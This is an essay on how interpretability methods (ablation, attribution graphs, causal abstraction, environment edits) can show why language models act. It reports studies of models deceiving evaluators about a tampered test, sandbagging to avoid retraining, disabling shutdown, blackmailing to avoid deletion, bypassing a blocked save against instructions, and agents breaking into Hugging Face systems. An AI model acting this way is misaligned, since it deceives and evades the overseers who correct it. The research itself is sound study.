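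A joint ablation also does not show which of two reasons the agent acted on. When H and R are both missing, the warning stops in the agent that checks for a request first and in the agent that weighs both reasons at once. The 2015 definition suggests also removing R alone while holding the later parts of the harm route at their activations from the original run. In the agent that checks for a request first, the warning then stops, which identifies R as the cause of the warning. Such a test of actual causation is usually only imaginary, since nobody can freeze Billy's rock in mid-air, but researchers can run it on a network because they can freeze activations.

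None of these methods helps someone who thinks the agent's aim explains its action, because removing H would stop the warning whether the agent wanted the investor to know about the harm or wanted credit for exposing it.

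## Whether attributions and circuits explain why one output was chosen

Ablation and patching show what changes when researchers alter part of a network. Researchers use attributions and circuits to also learn how a particular input led to a particular output. For the invented agent, this would mean tracing the harm from the words in the file, through the network, to the warning. Such a trace still depends on a contrast and a causal field, both of which researchers choose when they set it up.

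### Attribution scores and their baselines

*Integrated gradients* is a common attribution method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017. It compares the actual input with a second input, the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

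Here $F$ is the output measure, $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two outputs, so they explain why the network produced this output rather than the baseline's. Any input feature that has the same value in both inputs scores 0, however much the output depends on it. If the baseline is a black image, the black pixels of a photograph score 0 even when they show the object the network recognised.

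Suppose the agent is working, nobody has asked for a warning, and its score for warning is $F = h \times u$, where $h$ and $u$ stand for H and U as numbers between 0 and 1. On this run both are 1. As the baseline, a researcher uses the averages from the month described earlier, when one file in ten was harmful and eight runs in ten were unsupervised. From the baseline to this run, $h$ rises from 0.1 to 1 and $u$ from 0.8 to 1.

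The rate at which $F$ increases with $h$ is $u$, which averages 0.9 along the way. Since $h$ rises by 0.9, H scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For U, $h$ averages 0.55 and $u$ rises by 0.2, so the score is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11.

| Baseline | Score for H | Score for U |
|---|---|---|
| One file in ten harmful, eight runs in ten unsupervised | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Eight files in ten harmful, one run in ten unsupervised | 0.11 | 0.81 |
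| Harmless file, supervised | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher using the first baseline would report that the harm caused the warning, while one using the second would report that the lack of supervision did, even though the agent and the run are the same. S scores 0 in every row because it is working in every baseline. If we included S in the formula and used a baseline with S, H and U all off, each would score one-third.

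The choice of output measure adds a second contrast. Suppose S adds 3 to both the agent's score for warning and its score for silent compliance, while H adds 2 to the score for warning only. If we attribute the score for warning, S gets 3 and H gets 2. If we attribute the difference between the two scores, S gets 0 and H still gets 2.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found what may be a real case of this in Qwen-3, a family of open language models. The largest model they traced completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Only a small share of the influence on "an" passed through features that represent accountants. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest came from features that recognise the need for an article and make both "a" and "an" more likely. If so, those features would enable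 the model to produce an article, and the accountant features would explain why it chose "an" rather than "a".

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way to trace a single output through a language model. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps that led to one word on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

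1. They train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. It has a very large number of units, called features, but only about a hundred are active at each word, and many of them stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, they put the transcoder in place of the neurons and add correction terms for whatever it gets wrong. They also freeze the *attention patterns*, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The effects of the features on one another then simply add up.
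3. They draw an arrow from each feature to the later ones it affects. The size of an arrow is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of the connection, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$.
4. They remove the less influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, then change those features in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

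These arrows also have a baseline, since each one measures what the later feature would lose if the earlier one were at 0. Most features are off most of the time, so 0 is a more reasonable baseline here than it was for part H in the previous section, which never produced a 0.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

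So the Texas features explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the capital features explain why it named a capital at all. The but-for test would count both as causes, but these experiments also show which contrast each set of features explains.

A graph describes the substitute network, which might reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The substitute also predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. They present these cases as proof that certain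 mechanisms exist, which is fair as long as nobody assumes the cases are typical.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about somebody, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. They identified these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

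Suppose the invented agent has a feature that responds to a supervisor and blocks warnings. On an unsupervised run that feature would be off, so the graph would trace the warning to the harm and omit supervision. A reader could easily take this as evidence that H was the cause and U only an enabling condition, but supervision would be missing only because the graph leaves out inactive features.

### Where the model attended

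Because the attention patterns are frozen, they are in effect part of Mackie's causal field, and the graph cannot show them as a cause. This omission matters little for the Dallas prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where it made their graphs essentially useless. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku adds "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show why the model attended to that word. In another example, Haiku has to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that the "B" in the answer came from the list of options, but not why the model chose B rather than C.

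In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score that depends jointly on what is there and on what is at the current position. Leaving aside some bias and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, w_{ij}$$

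Here $a_i$ is the activation of a feature at the current position, $b_j$ is the activation of a feature at the earlier position, and $w_{ij}$ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. The largest terms show which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention to the earlier position.

In the Sally case, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the question about the war, the heads attended more to whichever option carried "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the answer.

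The method also showed that when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded to pairs that fit together and others to pairs that clash. Giving these heads "red" instead of "yellow" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Surprisingly, Haiku did not seem to work out the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow".

Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation has to include why the head attended to one position rather than another. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. In the question about the war, correction terms also hid part of how the "correct answer" features arose. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a method that identifies the signals behind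 each head's attention from a single run, without a substitute network or patching.

### A rhyme word chosen in advance

The same research includes a case where the trace leads to something like an aim. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. This suggests that Haiku didn't improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one word at a time could do. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

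When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku chose "habit" more often and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the model steered the line towards "green". Making the same change at any other position had no effect.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. This figure does not measure how well the rest of the line suited the new word. The model led up to "green" naturally in "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which followed a line about moonlight, but not in "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a bot called Claude. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the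 model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of the later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to write words that prepare for it. In their contrasting example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and this may cause it to say "Austin" later, but it would have written "is" anyway. The second condition makes planning resemble an aim, because the outcome influences the choice of means.

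The "rabbit" example satisfies both conditions. When "rabbit" was blocked, the model also reached a different rhyme by a different route, which suggests that it was aiming at a rhyme and that "rabbit" was one way to get there. But "habit" was already active as an alternative, so the model did not have to find a new solution, and the aim lasted for only one line. It seems reasonable to call this a small aim, meaning an outcome towards which behaviour is directed. The exclusion argument also seems weaker here, because the features that represent the outcome are among the activations that produce the line, so the aim and the mechanism are not competing explanations.

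It is less clear how many models do this. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples, which outsiders cannot reproduce because the model is closed. They tested 23 open models. They took the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme sound and on lines with another, then added this difference at a single position. This changed both the rhymes and the words before them. For example, one model's line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

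Other results suggest that this is too strong. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words they wrote before it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words had. These models met the first condition for planning in verse but largely failed the second. The larger ones did meet both when they chose "an" before "accountant".

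The difference may lie partly in where researchers intervene. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. In all three model families they studied, the larger models carried this information. They then patched in activations from a poem with another rhyme. In most models, this changed the rhyme when they patched the last word of the first line but had almost no effect when they patched the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B behaved like Haiku, switching to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples when they patched the line break.

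In the other models, changing the activations at the last word may have changed only the information the model later retrieved to produce a rhyme, which would not require a plan. The information was present at the line break, but the models did not use it there, just as the invented agent does not use its log entry.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

In Haiku, changing the features that explained the rhyme was also a good way to change the rhyme. This is not always the case. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how language models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They scrambled the landmark's name so that the model no longer produced the answer, then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the name recovered the answer best, so these layers seemed to store the fact. The researchers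 then edited the weights in these layers to change which facts the model gave.

Peter Hase and colleagues checked in 2023 whether the first result supported the second. If a fact is stored in a certain layer, that layer should be the best place to edit it. They found almost no relationship between how strongly restoring a layer brought back a fact and how well editing that layer changed it. The choice of layer alone predicted editing success far better. One variant of the editing task showed a weak relationship.

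Restoring a state tests whether it carried enough information to produce the answer on this prompt, whereas an edit has to change the answers to many prompts and can do so by overriding the information elsewhere on its path through the model.

A successful edit is also weak evidence about where something is stored. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch described a case in 2025 where the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as adjusting the whole model. Localisation can still help with editing, depending on the method used. Phillip Guo and colleagues found in 2024 that edits to the parts that look up a fact carried over better to other ways of asking about it, and were harder to undo by further training, than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

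Hitchcock holds that we look for causes to find what is worth changing, but the part of a model that carried a fact may not be the best place to intervene. A laboratory that traced its coding agent's bug to certain layers would still have to test whether retraining those layers prevented similar bugs.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network contains only one circuit that can reproduce a given behaviour by itself. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

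They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logical steps, such as "the first input is on and the second is off". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations. The researchers also started with two different algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

In networks of the same kind, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

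Some of this multiplicity is overdetermination, as with the two bullets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Either part alone reproduces the behaviour. If A is removed from the intact network, the output stays on because B is still there, but a circuit containing only A predicts that it will turn off. Only the circuit with both parts correctly predicts the result of removing either part. In larger networks, it is still an open problem which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

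So a circuit that works in isolation may be only one of several sets of components sufficient for the output, and it might not have produced that output by itself in the full network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But a laboratory that wants to know whether its agent was scheming can't accept two incompatible accounts just because both fit the agent's behavior.

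Studies of models larger than toy networks also find several circuits for one behaviour, but they disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds circuits with different parts that do the same job and can replace one another, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the choice between them would matter fairly little. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, circuits from equally defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neurons that researchers would normally report, and finds that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. In one of its experiments, zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

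A single circuit can also hide more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit that combined the mechanisms for two tasks and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as separate circuits did. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions that let their evidence single out one explanation. This seems reasonable, and researchers can do it while still looking for circuits.

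### Matching a simpler account to a network

A list of parts is still not an explanation that people can easily use. They usually want a simpler account, such as "the agent warns if it finds harm and nobody is supervising". *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such an account is true of a network. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set it out, researchers pair each variable in the account with a group of neurons and specify how to read the variable's value from their activations. The account matches the network if

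$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the account after the corresponding intervention, and $\tau$ translates the state of the network into the terms of the account. In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the equivalent change in the account.

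Suppose a researcher runs the invented agent on a harmful file but gives part H the activation it has on a harmless one. The equivalent change in the account is to set "the file shows harm" to "no", and the account then predicts that the agent will comply silently. If the network does comply silently, the account matches it for this intervention.

Geiger and colleagues use a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. According to the account, it checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs "yes" if both checks give the same answer. No single neuron represents the first check. One neuron records how far the first input exceeds the second, and another records the reverse, so the first two inputs are equal exactly when both neurons are at 0.

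For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first check fails, the second succeeds, and the network outputs "no". If we then give the first two neurons the activations they have when their inputs are equal, the answer changes to "yes", as the account predicts.

Geiger and colleagues adopt an interventionist view of explanation like Woodward's. To explain something is to identify what makes a difference to it, answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and make some control possible, at least in principle. An account that matches the network under all the relevant interventions does these things, so on this view it explains what the network does. This is the best case for the mechanistic programme because it requires a circuit to do far more than give the right outputs.

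The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an account of a model can pass intervention tests and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a model has two inputs that always have the same value, but only the first affects the output. A simpler account says that the *second* input produces the output. This account passes because the post's definition requires interventions only on the steps between input and output, and the two values agree on every permitted input. Its predictions would be wrong if the inputs differed.

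One reply to the post is that every causal model assumes something about its inputs, so the account should include the condition "when the two inputs are equal". The post's author agrees that the account would then predict correctly, but denies that it would explain what the model does with those inputs. The author seems right. Mackie's formula counted the Manchester hooters as a cause of the Londoners' leaving work in much the same way, because the hooters always accompanied the real cause. In both cases, the remedy is to change one factor without the other.

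Geiger and colleagues recognise the related danger that loose rules for pairing variables with neurons would allow too many claims about what a network represents. They think the best way to study these questions is to examine how well an account generalises and predicts. This approach would expose the false account in the puzzle if researchers tried inputs where the two values differ.

They may not think to do so. Suppose a laboratory tests its coding agent only in simulations, and every simulation without a supervisor also contains fake customer data. The explanation that the agent plants bugs because nobody is watching could pass every test, even if the agent was responding to the fake data. The mistake would show only when the agent worked unsupervised on real data.

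## Whether experiments can show what a model was aiming at

To find out whether the coding agent was responding to the fake customer data or to the lack of a supervisor, the laboratory could remove the data and leave the agent unsupervised. A change like this to a model's prompt, files or situation is an *environment edit*. Like an ablation, it is a but-for test, though it changes what the model encounters and not the network. It is most useful when two suspected motives predict different behaviour after the change.

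*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses such edits in a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, to collect possible motives. They then test those motives with environment edits and other experiments. Because nobody can look up the true motive, the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. Aditya and Gerson used much the same method to separate motivating from enabling factors, and their results can be used to check whether the separation holds up.

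### The funding email

Their main case is the funding email described at the start. The company was in Myanmar, and Kimi K2.5 learned from a legal review in the company's files that the largest client, a government agency, used the company's product for surveillance. According to the prompt, the model was part of an automated workflow and people rarely reviewed the logs. Kimi disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs, refused the task in fewer than 10%, and silently complied in the rest. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never disclosed anything.

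Aditya and Gerson first checked that Kimi was reacting to the surveillance. When they gave the legal review harmless content, disclosure fell to 0%. They also checked whether Kimi behaved differently when it wrote that it might be in a test. Kimi wrote this in fewer than 10% of runs, and it disclosed about as often in those runs as in the others. The researchers left those runs out of the analysis.

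They then read the reasoning and listed the motives it suggested, such as ethical concern, legal duty and a wish to protect the investors. Each edit in the table weakens one suspected factor, except those in the second and last rows.

| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Sentence about the unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
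| Review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company based in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The researchers removed the ethical content by changing the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles. This had the largest effect of any single-factor edit, so they conclude that ethical concern was the main motive and that several other motives contributed. Protecting the company was probably not one of them, because Kimi still disclosed in 57% of runs when they added a warning that disclosure would probably put the company out of business.

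These are rates, but they also say something about individual runs. Of the disclosures in the original setting, the share that would not have happened without a given factor is at least

$$\frac{P(\text{disclosure}) - P(\text{disclosure after the edit})}{P(\text{disclosure})}$$

The share is 30/65 (46%) for the ethical content and 14/65 (22%) for the workflow sentence. The true shares may be higher, because an edit can also turn some silent runs into disclosures, hiding part of the loss. So at least one disclosure in five depended on the workflow sentence, though the rates do not identify which ones.

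### Whether the enabling factor differs in kind

Aditya and Gerson classify the unsupervised workflow as an enabling factor because, on their account, it cannot create a wish to disclose and only affects whether the model acts on one. Their evidence comes from combining two edits.

| Legal review | With the workflow sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 65% | 51% |
| Nothing troubling | 0% | 0% |

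The surveillance leads to disclosures whether or not the sentence is included. Without the surveillance, including the sentence leads to none. The researchers conclude that the sentence amplifies the behaviour but does not cause it on its own.

The size of the effect cannot explain the difference, because removing the sentence lowered disclosure by 14 points, more than the edits for legal duty (9 points) or investor protection (11 points), both of which they count as motives. The sentence is also not an enabling condition in the strict sense of something that had to be present, because half of the runs still ended in disclosure without it. The invented agent, by contrast, never sends an unrequested warning when somebody is supervising.

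The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. If the file contains nothing troubling, the model has nothing to disclose, so no other factor could have raised the rate either. A wish to protect investors would fail the same test, since it cannot lead a model to reveal a problem that does not exist. The test would therefore classify at least one of the motives as an enabling factor.

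The table would look the same if both factors worked in the same way. The odds of disclosure are 65 to 35 (1.86) with the workflow sentence and 51 to 49 (1.04) without it, so the sentence multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Suppose it does this for every file, and that without it Kimi would raise a false alarm about a harmless file once in 1,000 runs. With the sentence, Kimi would do so about 1.8 times in 1,000. An experiment with a hundred runs in each condition would most likely record 0% in both. The rates are therefore compatible with both factors raising the odds of disclosure, one more strongly than the other.

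What Kimi wrote is better evidence for the distinction. In runs where it complied silently, it often still described the surveillance as very serious, then argued that disclosure was a decision for the company's leaders. It seems that Kimi was concerned and that something else determined whether it acted on that concern. We would expect this if having a motive and acting on it are separate steps, provided that the reasoning text reflects what drives the model.

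The text is less clear about where the workflow sentence belongs. In some runs that ended in disclosure, the model cited the lack of review, which Aditya and Gerson interpret as the thought that nobody else would catch the problem. But in one run without disclosure, the model cited the automated workflow as a reason to stick to improving the pitch.

The thought that nobody else will catch the problem also makes the sentence look like part of a motive. The lack of supervision allowed the invented agent's warning to get through without being intercepted, but for Kimi it may have made a warning necessary, because a person who read the logs might have told the investors. If a model stops warning people once somebody else is certain to do it, that suggests it was aiming to have them informed, according to the definitions of intention discussed earlier. Adding that a lawyer will brief the investors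 tomorrow would test this more directly than removing the sentence does.

Two further comparisons could show whether the workflow sentence and the surveillance play different kinds of role. If the sentence enables action in general, it should also make Kimi more likely to do other things that nobody requested, such as correcting an error in a different document, while the surveillance should not. A motive should also affect what the model says when it discloses. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical content, Kimi stopped citing human rights as a reason, and the share of its explanations that gave any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%. If removing the workflow sentence made disclosures rarer but did not change their content, the sentence would control only whether Kimi disclosed, while the file also controlled what it disclosed. This difference in specificity would support calling the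 sentence an enabling factor.

### Reasons that hide each other

Moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the country seemed irrelevant. The result changed after Aditya and Gerson removed several other factors and then a remark in the legal review. The remark said the company's investor materials described the client's work as "regional security services" without identifying the client.

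| With several other factors removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Remark about the investor materials kept | 18% | 13% |
| Remark removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the remark made no difference when the company was in Myanmar, and changing the country made little difference when the remark was present, but removing both the remark and the Myanmar location nearly eliminated disclosure. The invented agent shows the same pattern when it has both a harmful file and a request to warn.

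A laboratory that had tested the country only in the original setting would have ruled it out as a cause. Most of the original disclosures probably did not depend on it. But the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition could still count it as a cause of some of them, because it lets us suppose that the other reasons were absent.

### Recipients and stated reasons

Aditya and Gerson kept the files the same and changed who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 65% for new investors, 56% for a company considering an acquisition, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. If Kimi simply objected to the surveillance, it should have disclosed it at a high rate to almost all of these recipients.

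They conclude that Kimi was protecting people who were about to make a financial decision, rather than exposing the truth as widely as possible. This fits the low rate for the regulator, who could have done more about the surveillance than an investor could. Confidentiality may explain part of the pattern, though. The legal review was an internal document, so telling a reporter about it would be a leak, while telling the board would not. The low rate for the internal newsletter suggests that confidentiality doesn't explain everything.

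The researchers also asked Kimi about its reasons. In one version of the task, it had to write a note justifying each change to the email. In another experiment, it ranked five motives after it had disclosed.

| Motive | Notes that mention it | Fall in disclosure after the matching edit | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 11 points | fourth |
| Legal compliance | 97% | 9 points | second |
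| Ethical concern | 84% | 30 points | first, as "human rights" |

The notes mention ethical concern least often of the three, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. Aditya and Gerson suggest that Kimi overstates reasons that sound like obligations. A more charitable reading is that these reasons can be real without making much difference. If investor protection moved Kimi in every run, but ethical concern would usually have been enough without it, the notes would be accurate and removing investor protection would still have a small effect. The result for the country shows that reasons in this case can mask one another's effects.

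The ranking agrees better with the edits, which suggests that forcing a model to choose is more informative than letting it list every respectable reason. But the answer depends on the options. When the researchers asked what about emailing the investor had made Kimi disclose, all 70 answers chose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account. Human rights was not a separate option in that question.

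Other work on self-reports is mixed. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) examines models that became harmful as an unintended result of further training. These models described their own harmfulness accurately, both after that training and after researchers reversed it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours when asked. Both studies concern a model's general tendencies, and neither shows that a model knows why it acted on a particular occasion.

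### A lie that depended on who wrote the note

Aditya and Gerson also gave DeepSeek R1 a simple mathematics test. Its files included a note in which a previous instance of the model said it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

R1 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was the same model as the note's author and should therefore act consistently with it, which suggested an unusual motive. When the researchers changed the author to a whistleblowing developer but kept the reason for the tampering the same, R1's rate of deception fell sixfold, to 7.4%. The rates for the other models they tested fell by half at most.

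R1 expressed doubts about the note in 12.2% of runs when the author was a previous instance and in 16.6% when it was a developer. That difference is too small for greater trust in its own notes to explain the drop. The researchers also discarded each sentence about the author's identity as R1 produced it and had the model write a different one. Deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences contributed to it, although most of the deception remained without them. R1 also lied much less when the researchers deleted the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note, so its motive was not a fixed loyalty to earlier instances.

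The case is a useful comparison for Kimi's workflow sentence. R1 lied in only 1 of 86 runs when the previous instance had tampered with the test just for fun. The author's identity produced almost no deception without a serious reason for the tampering, just as the workflow sentence produced no disclosures without the surveillance. Yet Aditya and Gerson call self-consistency the primary driver of R1's deception and the workflow an enabling factor for Kimi. Both labels may be correct, but the pattern of rates cannot distinguish them. The difference must come from how the models reasoned, or from what seems to a human reader like a reason for acting.

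### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Environment edits have been more decisive when the question was whether a model had an alarming motive at all. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated reports of what looked like self-preservation: models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating such incidents, they found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

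Aditya and Gerson found something similar in a test where a document said that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lose the skill through further training and not be deployed. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. After edits made clear that the developers were not asking for a low score, the rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. The threat remained, so a model trying to avoid the consequences should have kept scoring low. R1 seems to have taken the document as a hint about what its developers wanted.

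These edits rule out any motive strong enough to outweigh a clear instruction. A weak preference for staying on might still have affected the outcome, with the ambiguity as an enabling condition. To test this, researchers could keep the unclear instructions and replace the shutdown with an interruption that did not threaten the model, such as a request to switch to another task. If the model ignored the interruption just as often, there would be no reason to mention self-preservation.

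Other experiments leave more room for such a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which people were going to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and the model blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The rate was 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. The instruction clearly mattered, but 18% is still a high rate. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that threats to a model and conflicts between its goals and those of others increase unsanctioned behaviour, in line with earlier work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the shutdown study as a first attempt at a problem that is easier than telling whether a model is scheming.

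### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Even if nobody can observe a motive directly, researchers can ask what else would be true if the model had it. In an example from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work, but existing errors in the software blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by getting round the block without fixing all the errors, and it often remarked in its reasoning on how much work fixing them would take.

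If the model was avoiding effort, it should have done so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. When researchers described the situation as somebody else's, the model never said that the errors were best left alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. These results are better evidence of a motive than one edit could provide, because a single explanation predicted several results that need not have occurred together.

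The researchers then tested whether the model knew that its developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model with something to hide to pick the narrower review more often. The tested model did not, but they warn that it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. *Model Incrimination* likewise reports that its case that the model did not knowingly defy its user rests on an absence of evidence.

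*Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes prediction a general standard for explanations. Its system, CHIVE, takes 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the language model Gemma wrote a faulty function for choosing a random number, apparently because the function's inputs had misleading names. If this explanation is correct, renaming the inputs should prevent the error, and anyone can check that prediction.

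This standard lets researchers recognise a bad explanation without knowing the true cause. Karvonen and colleagues score only predictions about measured results, and don't assume that the investigator's written explanations are correct. They also used the results to train two models, each to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. Both improved, including on a kind of case absent from their training, in which a prompt contains a hint about the answer and the model must predict whether removing the hint would change its reply. This suggests that training can improve some self-reports.

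However, predicting the effects of edits does not distinguish motives from enabling conditions. Someone who correctly predicted that removing the workflow sentence would cut Kimi's disclosures to 51% would fully meet the standard, whether they classed the sentence as a motive or an enabling condition. Under this standard, as under the equal-status view, anything that makes a difference counts.

### A motive inferred without edits

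In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to have done so primarily to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

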